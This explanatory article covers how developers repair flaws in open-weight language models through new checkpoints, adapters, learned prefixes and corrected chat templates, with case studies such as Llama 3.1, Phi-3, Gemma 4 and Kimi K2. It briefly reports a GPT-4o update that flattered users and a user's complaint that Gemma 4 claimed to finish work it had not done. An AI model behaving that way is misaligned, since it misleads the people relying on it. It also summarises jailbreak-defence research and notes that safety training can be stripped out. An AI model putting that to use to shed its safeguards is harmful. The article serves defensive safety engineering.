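# Fixing Flaws in Open-Weight AI Models Through New Versions

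## What an open-weight model is and why a fix has to arrive as a new download

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, in some cases only after accepting a licence. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A typical language model has billions of them. Examples of open-weight models include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-source model as one that also comes with its other essential components, such as source code and training data, under terms that let people use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

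People keep finding flaws in models after release. A model may give dangerous instructions when a user words the request in a certain way, or agree with whatever the user believes. Such behaviour usually comes from the weights. The developer can train better weights, but it has no access to the copies on other people's machines, so those people get the fix only by downloading the new files and switching to them.

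### From the developer's repository to other people's machines

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Training took 39.3 million hours of processor time, according to Meta's model card, the document that describes a model and its limits. For each size, Meta published two checkpoints, which are fixed, saved sets of weights. One is a pretrained checkpoint, which continues a text, and the other is a tuned checkpoint, which Meta trained further to hold conversations helpfully and safely.

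Each checkpoint has its own repository on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Hugging Face describes a repository as a version-controlled folder. It holds the weights, the settings, the model card and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. Every change creates a new revision, and earlier revisions stay available. Some revisions leave the weights unchanged. Those listed for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model on the site of Protect AI, a security company, include an edit to the settings, an uploaded tokenizer, a new chat template and several rewrites of the model card.

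A language model reads one continuous string of text, and the chat template turns a conversation into that string, with markers that show who is speaking. Small formatting errors are enough to hurt performance, and the correct format can differ even between models made from the same base. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* gives the example of Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, which different teams made from the same base model and trained on quite different formats.

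Suppose three people use Llama 3.1. The first wants to run the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop. At 16 bits per weight, the precision in Meta's sample code, the weights alone take up about 16 gigabytes of memory. Many laptops can't spare that much, so the owner looks for a quantized copy, with weights stored at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes. Hugging Face suggests that uploaders put quantized copies in a separate repository, and the uploader is often a volunteer with no tie to the developer, so the laptop's owner may never visit Meta's page.

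Another person rents the 70-billion model from a cloud host, a company that runs models for its customers. Meta's entry in Microsoft's Azure catalogue is labelled "Version: 5" and shows an update in December 2025, but still lists a release date of July 2024. The number appears to count changes to the catalogue entry, since Meta's own version number for the model is 3.1. Customers get whatever the host runs, which can help because the host could switch them all at once.

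The last of the three works at a company that trains the 8-billion model further on its own customer letters and sells the result as an assistant. This further training is called fine-tuning, and a model made from another model is called a derivative. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four ways of making one: fine-tuning, quantizing, merging several models, and adding an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights loaded on top of an unchanged model. Meta's licence allows all this, provided that a derivative offered to others has a name beginning with "Llama". But fine-tuning changed the company's copy of the weights, so if Meta publishes a better checkpoint, the company can't switch to it without losing the effects of that training.

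### One server or many copies

With a hosted model, users send their requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fix to a hosted model. On Friday 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began moving all traffic back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, or even know that something had gone wrong.

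*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's August 2025 release of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not reverse. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss through its own paid interface; people run it on their own machines or in a rented cloud. If the same flattery had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI might have had a good checkpoint ready just as quickly, but most of the work would have remained. Everyone with a copy would have had to hear about the flaw, download many gigabytes, check that the new version still did the job, and switch.

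When OpenAI published the weights, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could train the safeguards away, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The same limit applies to well-meaning users who would gladly take a fix but have not heard that one exists.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, makes a similar admission in a risk framework it co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that an open-weight update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, and that nothing guarantees they will. It warns that when a large share of products is built on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause many of those products to fail at once.

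Hosted models have a drawback too, as the GPT-4o episode shows. The bad update reached users by the same route as the fix, and OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Unannounced changes are a particular problem for scientists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had three dated versions and that the default could change at each release, and it warns against assuming that a new version behaves much like the last. With open weights and enough computing power, a researcher can keep running a known version. So some holders value the fact that nobody else can change their copy, even though this also makes fixes slow.

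### What the developer lacks

The developer of an open-weight model has no full list of the people who hold it. Meta comes closer than most because it asks for contact details before a download and reviews requests, which can take a few days according to Meta's *Hugging Face* guide. But its licence lets people who download the model pass copies on, and Meta does not learn who receives them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits redistribution. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report on open weights, notes that both original models and modified offshoots can spread without the developer's knowledge.

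The developer also cannot push an update onto a holder's machine. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the download software fetches the latest revision of a repository by default and keeps the files on the user's disk. A program that requests the latest revision again will therefore pick up a corrected settings file, unless its owner has pinned it to one recorded revision. New weights usually do not arrive this way. A developer could add them to the old repository as another revision, but Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* gives the convention as one checkpoint per repository, with a new repository for a checkpoint trained on different data. A program that always requests the latest revision of Llama 3.1 will therefore not move to Llama 3.2 until someone changes the name in the code.

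Recalling a released model is the hardest option. Meta's licence requires holders to delete the model when the licence ends, and Meta may end it if they break the terms, but a flaw in the model is not a breach by the holder. Even if the duty to delete applied, Meta would have no practical way to check thousands of private disks. NTIA concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, stopping further downloads still has some use because it slows the spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner.

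Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. This makes the period before release especially valuable. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. Until then, Z.AI could still have repaired a flaw for everyone by changing the model on its own servers.

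### Point releases, date-stamped updates and new generations

After releasing a model's weights, a developer publishes any repaired version under a new name. A point release is a new checkpoint in the same model line with a small increase in the version number, such as Llama 3.1 after Llama 3. A date-stamped update keeps the model's name and adds a date. For example, DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, followed DeepSeek-R1, released that January. A new generation, such as Llama 4 after Llama 3, usually has a different architecture or different sizes and may need different hardware. In each case, the older checkpoint becomes a superseded version if the developer presents the new one as its replacement.

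No standard governs these labels, and a small change in version number can accompany a large change in the model. In Meta's card for Llama 3.1, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 29.1 for its Llama 3 predecessor, and 82.6 on one test of tool use, up from 48.3. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 34.6 to 30.4. When a new version fails at something the old one did correctly, the loss is called a regression. According to the card, users should also update the software that runs the model. Someone who wanted only a safety improvement from Llama 3.1 could reasonably hesitate, because they would have had to accept all of these changes.

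### In what sense a new version is the only channel

Meta says it will deliver safety improvements through later versions. Under "Status", the Llama 3.1 card describes the model as static and includes the line "Future versions of the tuned models will be released as we improve model safety", which goes on to credit community feedback. The card also lists addresses for reporting bugs, risky output and security problems. The Azure entry, last updated in December 2025, still has the same line.

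The commitment is weak. It covers the tuned models but not the pretrained ones, which many derivatives start from. It sets no date and does not specify which flaws would justify a new version. It also leaves out the terms of future releases, which matter to anyone who builds on a model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), in its case for fully open models, points out that the developer of an open-weight model may stop publishing improved checkpoints or attach stricter conditions to them. An organisation that relies on the model could then keep training the checkpoint it has, but it could not rebuild the model in a different way without the original data and recipes.

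Publishing new weights is the developer's "only channel" only for changing behaviour that the weights themselves hold. Other responses to a flaw can also be useful. The developer can correct a faulty template or settings file, or offer an add-on such as Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests and answers, which Meta supplied with Llama 3.1. A host can put a filter in front of the model, or rewrite the system prompt as OpenAI did that Sunday night. A holder with the skill and computing power can train the flaw out of its own copy. These measures are often quicker than a new checkpoint, but, as Casper and colleagues stress, anyone who runs the model can switch off a safeguard that sits outside the weights. When the developer offers a filter or corrected file, the holder still has to find out about it and install it.

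## Choosing between a file correction, an add-on and new weights

Suppose someone reports that Llama 3.1 8B explains how to make a poison when the request is worded in a certain way. The developer first has to reproduce the answer with the files it published, because the person may have used a quantized copy, a derivative or a host with its own system prompt, and any of these could be the cause. Sometimes the version is also unclear. After Microsoft replaced the weights of Phi-3 Mini in mid-2024, a user called HenkPoley asked the maker of a quantized copy to say whether it contained the new weights (*Maybe note in the readme if this uses the new 'June release'*).

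Once the developer has reproduced the flaw, it checks whether the cause lies in the weights or in the files around them. It can do this by running the original 16-bit weights on a conversation formatted exactly as in training. If the bad answer disappears, the chat template or the settings are probably the cause, and a corrected file may be enough. If the bad answer remains, the developer has to change the weights or add something to them.

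Some flaws involve both a file and the weights. The research institute Ai2 released its OLMo 2 models in November 2024, then realised that the versions tuned for conversation split text differently from their base models. Ai2's *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models* traces the difference to the tokenizer. Ai2 trained new tuned models because the existing ones had learned from text split the wrong way, and correcting only the tokenizer would have given them unfamiliar input.

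The developer also has to judge how severe the flaw is, based on how much harm it could do, how easily an ordinary user could trigger it, and whether the method is already public. If a model sometimes omits a closing bracket, the fix can wait for the next release. If anyone can get weapon instructions by adding one phrase to a prompt, even a partial fix is worth publishing that day.

### Five possible fixes

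The times below are rough and assume a small language model.

| Fix | Developer's work | Who must act | What can go wrong | How a user can decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected file | Minutes to edit, hours or days to test | Anyone whose software does not fetch the latest revision | Other software relied on the old file | Pin the old revision |
| Add-on | Minutes for a system prompt, hours or days for an adapter or learned prefix, longer for a new classifier | Everyone who runs the model | Users never load it, or it blocks harmless requests | Leave it out |
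| New weights under the old name | Days or weeks of training and testing | Nobody, where software fetches the latest revision | Behaviour changes without warning | Pin the old revision, if they hear of the change |
| Point release | The same training, plus a new repository and an announcement | Everyone who runs the model | Many people stay on the old version | Do nothing |
| Next generation | No separate work, but months of delay | Everyone, perhaps with new hardware | The flaw stays open in the meantime and may recur | Do nothing |

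A file correction, an add-on and new weights require very different amounts of computing. In PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files*, the main settings file is 779 bytes long, so correcting it takes almost no computing. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a learned prefix for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 1.7 processor-hours, including data processing and their own evaluation. They estimate that the safer checkpoint it imitated had taken about 96. Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct* lists 512 processors and ten days for training a model with 3.8 billion weights, or about 123,000 processor-hours. A point release usually takes far less processor time than that because the developer can continue from an existing checkpoint. A developer would also need to test more widely before a release than the researchers did, which may well take longer than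 training a small patch.

### Adapters as patches

An adapter adds a correction to some of the model's matrices, the grids of numbers that hold most of its weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original model multiplies an input x by a matrix W, while the patched model computes Wx + BAx. The matrix A reduces x to a few numbers (16 in a rank-16 adapter), and B expands them to the size of the original output. Training adjusts only A and B.

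This makes the file small. Llama 3.1 8B represents each unit of text as 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. Each layer has a query matrix and a value matrix that help the model draw on earlier text. The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so a rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters. The value matrix has 1,024 outputs, so its adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. Over 32 layers, that comes to about 6.8 million parameters, or 14 megabytes at 16 bits each. The full model takes up about 16 gigabytes, nearly 1,200 times as much. At 100 megabits per second, the adapter downloads in about a second and the full model in a little over 20 minutes.

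Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested whether such a file can fix a safety flaw. They trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, each paired with a safe answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain what the model should refuse) fell from 18.3% to 0.45% on a set of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the weights on the same examples stopped almost all attacks, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3 and the model often refused harmless requests.

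Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the directions in which their adapters made changes. A matrix acts mainly along certain directions in its input space, and the adapters made most of their changes along other directions, so they interfered little with the matrix's existing effects. The method worked less well on Mistral 7B, where attack success fell from 56.7% to 7.15% but the MMLU score also dropped, from 56.8 to 53.4.

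Developers rarely find every jailbreak at once, so Mou and colleagues also split 15 types into three groups and trained on them in successive rounds. The attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%. Scores for open-ended conversation fell by 3.6% over the three rounds. That seems a small decline, but a developer planning many rounds would have to monitor it.

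### Learned prefixes

A learned prefix is a set of trained vectors placed before the user's text. A vector is a list of numbers, and a language model first turns each unit of text into one. Arif and colleagues added 50 vectors, which need not match any real words. For Llama 2 7B, that means 50 × 4,096, or about 200,000 trainable numbers, in a 4.71-megabyte file. The model's own weights stay fixed. To load the patch, the host or user needs software that accepts vectors, not only text.

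To train the prefix, the developer needs a second, safer model. Ideally, the prefix would make the flawed model's probabilities for each next word match the safer model's. A paid interface to the safer model may not give access to its probabilities, so Arif and colleagues used only its written answers. They first trained the prefix to imitate those answers, then trained it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the safer model's answer marked as better and the flawed model's as worse. Imitation alone produced fluent text but added little safety, while training on the pairs alone reduced toxic output but damaged the writing.

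They tried the method on versions of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that were too willing to comply, with 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests succeeding on each. A written instruction to answer safely lowered the rates to 40%, 57% and 28% respectively, and the learned prefix lowered all three to zero. This is strong evidence that a prefix can teach refusal, but the flaw was easy to repair because the models had been fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without safety examples. The test measured only attack success and fluency, so it doesn't show whether the patched models also refused harmless requests.

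Results on toxic language were more mixed. For Llama 2 7B, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 tries fell from 99% to 12.5%, lower than the reference model's 47%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 98% to 46%, compared with 36% for the reference. On Llama 2 7B, the prefix cut toxicity by 69% and a rank-16 adapter cut it by 73%, but the prefix added only 2.5% overhead at inference, compared with 24% for the adapter.

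Prefix patches do not combine well. When a patch for toxicity was averaged with one for gender bias, every test prompt could produce a toxic answer. Training the second patch on top of the first and loading both gave a toxic rate of 83%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone. Continuing to train a single prefix on both problems worked best, with a rate of 58%. Arif and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple concatenation can combine patches, which is hard to reconcile with the 83% rate. A developer with a second flaw to fix would do better to publish one retrained patch than to ask users to collect several.

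### Patches for models that other people have changed

The company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its customer letters could keep its fine-tuning and add a patch to its existing weights. *TRACE* (2026) describes a patch that the developer trains once and then adds to any model fine-tuned from the same base. The company does not have to share its data, and nobody has to adjust the patch for each model. Diff vectors, which are the difference between two checkpoints, are also added to a model's weights.

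*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) reports that across seven base models, adapters trained on specialist data had an attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% when the training included safety examples. The specialist data need not have contained anything harmful. The paper's patch is NeWTral, a separate tool that takes a finished adapter's weights and produces safer ones. A publisher trains the tool once, and anyone can then download and run it without the original data.

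*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a still smaller patch that needs no training. The developer extracts a rank-1 correction from a safely tuned model and applies it to fine-tuned models of the same family. On Llama models, it matched RESTA, an earlier repair method, in overall score but did worse on needless refusals. On Qwen models, the trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper. The correction can also help attackers, presumably because anyone who knows which direction strengthens refusals can subtract it, so the team plans to review the adapters for misuse before releasing them.

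### System prompts and companion classifiers

A recommended system prompt is the quickest add-on, because the developer can write one in minutes and users can paste it in. But the tests by Arif and colleagues suggest it may remove less than half of the problem.

Another add-on is a companion classifier such as Llama Guard 3, which screens requests and answers. A chart from Meta's Llama 3.1 paper, reproduced by Notebookcheck, shows that this filtering significantly reduced dangerous responses from the 405-billion-parameter model across 13 categories. But the classifier takes up memory and time. The main version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, so a laptop that barely runs one model of that size would need room for a second. Classifiers can also have flaws of their own, as Meta found with another one, Prompt Guard.

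Probes are a kind of classifier that takes less compute to run. They read the numbers inside the main model as it works, which ties them to one version of that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined the effect of adding an adapter to the model while leaving the probe unchanged. Adapters trained for safety pushed the false alarm rate further above its intended level than a general-purpose adapter did, and the effect was worst after only 25 training steps. The study's tentative explanation is that safety training moves harmless prompts closer to what the probe treats as harmful. A developer that publishes a safety adapter should therefore recheck any probe before recommending it for use with the adapter.

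### Whether add-ons make new versions unnecessary

If a 14-megabyte file can remove a flaw, asking everyone to download 16 gigabytes seems wasteful. For someone on a slow connection, the small file may be the only fix they ever install. Arif and colleagues also point out that a patch is easy to remove if it causes trouble.

The weakness of an add-on is that the flawed model stays the default. Someone who downloads the model later gets the old behaviour unless they also find and load the add-on. The same is true of volunteers who make quantized copies and companies that build derivatives. With corrected weights, all of these people would get the fix without having to know about the flaw.

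Stopping hostile users is a weaker reason to prefer new weights. They can leave out an add-on, but they can also keep the old checkpoint or train the safeguards out of the new one. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes. It still sees some value in external safeguards, which protect against accidents and unskilled misuse and which product developers can build on. So the best argument for new weights is that they protect careless or uninformed people, who probably far outnumber determined attackers.

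Developers can also publish an adapter as soon as it passes its tests, then permanently add BA to W and release the result as a new checkpoint. The merged model doesn't need the adapter's extra computation, and its users get the fix without having to remember to load it.

### New weights under the old name

A developer can also put new weights in the existing repository. Software that requests the latest revision will then download them without any code changes. When a flaw is severe, this is the closest an open-weight developer can get to an automatic update.

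Microsoft did this with Phi-3 Mini in June 2024, keeping the model's name. After further training, the model's score for producing JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, rose from 11.5 to 52.3, and its score on the science test GPQA rose from 23.7 to 30.6. Microsoft expected most users to benefit but advised them to test the model in their own applications, and it gave the identifier of the old revision for anyone who wanted to go back.

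Other people had to find their own ways to tell the two versions apart. RachidAR added the month to the title of a quantized copy, *RachidAR/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-Q6_K-GGUF (June 2024 Update)*. In *Update for the june 2024 update of the Phi 3 model*, BernardH asked the maker of a model derived from a sister model to release a new edition based on what some users were calling "3.1".

This confusion makes research harder to reproduce. If a paper names only "Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct", it could mean the version that scores 11.5 on JSON or the one that scores 52.3. Unless the author recorded the revision, a researcher who repeats the experiment and gets a different result cannot tell whether the paper was wrong or the weights have changed. The problem is common. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*,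 examined 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither the version in the name nor the documentation.

On 1 August 2024, ArthurZ, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed new weight files for the 8-bit version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The proposal, *8-kv-heads*, had no description. It replaced 105 of the 109 files and took effect on 9 August, and the model kept the same name.

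The change reduced the number of key-value heads, the parts of the model that store information about earlier text, from 16 to 8. The first files probably held each head twice so that the model could run across 16 processors. If so, the new files should give practically the same answers and use less memory. But users had to work out for themselves what had happened. On 10 August, the user razhan proposed correcting a leftover settings file in the main 405-billion-parameter repository, in *Update original/mp16/params.json*. Another user asked why the number had changed on the page of Unsloth AI's quantized copy, *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-bnb-4bit*.

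Ai2 was more careful when it replaced the OLMo 2 models. It gave the retrained models the original names, renamed the old ones and explained the change at the top of each model card. But the suffix for the old models changed between notices. A notice dated 18 December in Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct-RLVR2* (2024) gives it as "-legacy", while one dated 3 January 2025 in Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT* gives it as "-preview".

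### A point release or the next generation

A point release gives the new weights a new version number, so the old name still refers to the old weights. Ai2 did this with Olmo 3.1. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, Ai2 produced one of the new models by applying the training recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one. People could compare the new checkpoints with Olmo 3 before switching.

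The version number is little help in deciding how much testing to do. Ajibode and colleagues counted an average of 31 changes in major versions and 10 in minor ones, but found no significant difference between the two in the kinds of change.

Waiting for the next generation makes sense for a minor flaw, or when the repair needs a different architecture. Arif and colleagues estimate that there are one or two major releases a year, so a flaw reported just after a release could go unfixed for six months or more. A developer that decides to wait can still publish an add-on for people who need a fix sooner.

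Some developers have used licences to try to limit users' freedom to decline updates. Google's first terms for its Gemma models required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024, *21st February 2024*). Willison disliked the clause because running your own model normally protects you from updates that break carefully tested prompts. He found similar wording in other licences. Google loosened its terms later that year, according to The Decoder's *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family*, and Gemma 4 has a separate licence. The original clause would have been hard to enforce on private machines.

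## Correcting a model's repository without changing the weights

If the bad answer disappears when the developer formats the conversation correctly, the developer can fix the problem by editing a small file, sometimes just one line of it, and leave the weights as they are. The corrected file still has to reach everyone who has the old one, and many people have it inside a quantized copy that somebody else made.

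### Files that affect a model's behaviour

The chat template, a small program usually written in a language called Jinja, causes much of the trouble. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) points out that it runs on every prompt, although almost nobody reads it. A formatting error in the template usually makes the model's answers worse without producing an error message. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* calls this "severe, silent performance degradation".

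Some faults are easier to recognise. If a template leaves out the system prompt, the model seems to ignore its instructions because it never received them. A template can also leave out the tools, which are functions, such as a web search, that other software runs when the model outputs a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. In *chat template doesn't include tools*, users of a small model that the French company Mistral released in January 2025 found that its template left out both the list of tools and the results of earlier calls.

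The tokenizer can also be wrong. Microsoft released Phi-4 with a bug in the tokenizer definition and a smaller one in the template. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized copies of models and fine-tuning software, found both bugs and published corrected copies. These bugs explained the stray end-of-message markers that Willison, in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, reports seeing at the end of the model's answers.

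A separate list names the special tokens, which have reserved meanings, such as marking the end of an answer. Software stops generating when the model produces that end token. If the files name the wrong token, the software continues past the end of the answer, and the user sees endless output in which the model may write both sides of the conversation. Duplicate tokens are harder to spot. Raschka warns in *why prompt templates matter* that a program may add a second start token to text that already has one, which can change the model's behaviour even though the prompt looks almost identical.

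Generation settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more random as it increases. Willison noticed that Mistral recommends 0.15 for Mistral Small 3.2, whereas many models have a recommended temperature of 0.7. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores people reported for K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

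Some repositories also contain Python code. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, uses a Python program instead of a Jinja template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, has its own version of that code. If Moonshot corrects its program, vLLM's developers will have to make the same correction, and hosts will have to upgrade vLLM. An error in custom code may stop the model from loading, which makes the error easy to notice.

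People copy commands, temperatures and system prompts from the model card, so mistakes in it can spread to their own setups even though the card itself doesn't run. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* tells developers to run all their published code examples in a clean environment after a release.

A developer who corrects one of these files also has to look for duplicates. A chat template can be stored in its own file or in a field of the tokenizer's settings file, and AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* strongly recommends using only one of the two. If the developer corrects only one copy, users whose software reads the other will still get the old template.

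### From a proposed change to the user's machine

Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, is a good example of how a developer handles corrections. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user complained that the model made at most one successful tool call before answering, even when its reasoning included plans for another. A second user said that it reported finishing work it had not done. Google had already changed the chat template in April and May, and it passed these complaints to an internal team.

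The next correction began as a pull request, a proposed change that shows the old and new lines side by side. Anyone with an account can open one on a public model. Luciano Martins, a Google engineer, opened this one, and its description on Hugging Face lists several bugs in the old template. The template wrote Python's "None" where the format needed "null", lost the model's earlier reasoning during long chains of tool calls, and left the markers around some of the model's turns unbalanced. Users could read and try the new template before Google accepted it.

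Google merged the change on 15 July, which created a new revision with the same weights and a different template. Each size of Gemma 4 has its own repository, so Google had to repeat the merge for each. The version a user then received depended on how they had obtained the model.

| How the user loads the model | What arrives after the merge | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| From the main branch, the current state of the repository | The new template, the next time the software checks | Restart any program that is already running |
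| From a pinned revision | Nothing | Change the pin |
| From a local cache, without checking online | Nothing | Download the changed file |
| From a quantized copy with the template built in | Nothing, until the copy's maker updates it | Download the copy again or override its template |

Users who follow the main branch have the least to do. The software downloads only the changed file, a few kilobytes, and reuses the weights on disk. But a server that is already running will usually keep the old template in memory until someone restarts it.

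A user who pinned a revision can move to the new one with less worry than usual, because the list of changed files shows that the weights are the same. But someone has to tell them that there is a reason to move, and also tell any organisation that downloaded the model once and copied it to machines with no internet connection.

People who use a quantized copy of a model depend on whoever made the copy to add the correction. Many of these copies are in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file holds the weights, the tokenizer and the template together. Unsloth added Google's new template to its copies of Gemma 4 E4B on 17 July and to its copies of Gemma 4 12B on 24 July. Anyone who had downloaded a copy before its update still had the old template, even if they updated llama.cpp.

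A correct template inside the file doesn't always reach the model either. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* describes someone who used Ollama, another program for running models locally, to download a quantized Gemma 4 from Hugging Face. The model's page showed a long template, but Hugging Face served Ollama a generic one of a few lines, with no place for tools.

### Mistral Small 3.2

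Mistral published Mistral Small 3.2 in June 2025. Ollama calls it a minor update of 3.1 that follows instructions better and is less prone to endless repetition. Unsloth made GGUF copies and soon had to correct them. In *Chat template + tool calling fixes*, Unsloth's shimmyshimmer stressed that nothing was wrong with Mistral's original files.

One change concerned tool calls, whose format differs between 3.1 and 3.2. The other concerned how the template calculates yesterday's date. Mistral's suggested system prompt gives today's date and uses yesterday's as an example of how to interpret a word such as "yesterday". Unsloth replaced a date subtraction with rules covering 2024 to 2028, probably because some software that runs templates cannot subtract dates. The resulting system prompt matched Mistral's word for word.

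Some users' tool calls then failed. Whatever they asked, the model wrote about Tekken 7, a fighting game, and described Mistral as a French fighter with a move called the "French Kiss". Another user got a paragraph praising "the Mistral AI 7 large language model".

This probably happened because the conversation never reached the model. The code in *llama : one-off chat template fix for Mistral-Small-2503* shows that llama.cpp has a built-in template for this family of models, and that the template's name combines "mistral", "v7" and "tekken". Tekken is also the name of Mistral's tokenizer. If the software sent the model the template's name instead of the user's messages, an essay about a fighter called Mistral would be a reasonable continuation.

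Unsloth's staff narrowed down the fault with two tests. First, they loaded the model in software that uses Hugging Face's own template code and asked for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow. The model called both available tools correctly. Then they bypassed the template by typing the full formatted prompt into llama.cpp by hand and again got a valid call, which ruled out the quantized weights as the cause.

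The remaining possible cause was how llama.cpp ran the template. llama.cpp had been supplying the year 1970, the point from which computers count time. Unsloth's date rules did not cover 1970, so the template stopped with an error. Unsloth added an exception for that year and made one other change. A user who had noticed only the 1970 exception reported that the Tekken answers continued.

Unsloth offered two ways to get the fix. People could download the whole model again, about 15 gigabytes for a 4-bit copy, or copy the template from the model's page into a text file and start llama.cpp with an option that points to that file. Two users confirmed that the text file worked.

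Other users had more trouble. One copied an older template from the same repository by mistake, couldn't get llama.cpp to accept it and downloaded the model again. Tool calls then worked, but every answer ended with a stray marker from a different model's format. The user later said that the model had controlled their home devices better with the wrong template than with the right one. Another user's program crashed whenever an earlier assistant message had no text, because the template tried to read the first item of an empty message. That user published a one-line check that fixed the crash, and a third user found that it also fixed some of their tool calls.

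None of these faults would have shown up in a test with a single program. A template that works in one program can fail in another, so the maker of a quantized copy has to test the template in all the common ones.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot's own files for Kimi K2 needed correcting. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of about 4,000 requests in late 2025. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones on Moonshot's service, but only 218 valid calls when vLLM ran the published files.

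Most of the failures came from one missing option. A prompt for Kimi K2 has to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the template adds the marker only if the software turns on an option. Moonshot's code accepted this option through a catch-all for extra options. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's code lists by name, so it dropped this one without warning. The model then continued the user's text instead of replying. Moonshot fixed this by naming the option in its tokenizer settings. The tester also proposed changing vLLM to pass on such standard options.

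Another fault appeared when an earlier message in the conversation was empty. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to check the type of content it received.

After these corrections, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The tester advised vLLM users to use a revision of the repository that includes the corrected template. Anyone who had pinned the earlier revision had exactly the same weights as in the corrected version, but their model still failed at more than four out of five tool calls in vLLM.

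The score still fell short of Moonshot's own service because more than 300 calls were invalid. In some of them, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking any token that would name an unavailable tool. Editing the template can't do that, so the fix had to come from the host's software. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that vLLM 0.31 added this kind of blocking. With it, newer Kimi and DeepSeek models reach 100% on the required format.

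### Deciding whose correction to trust

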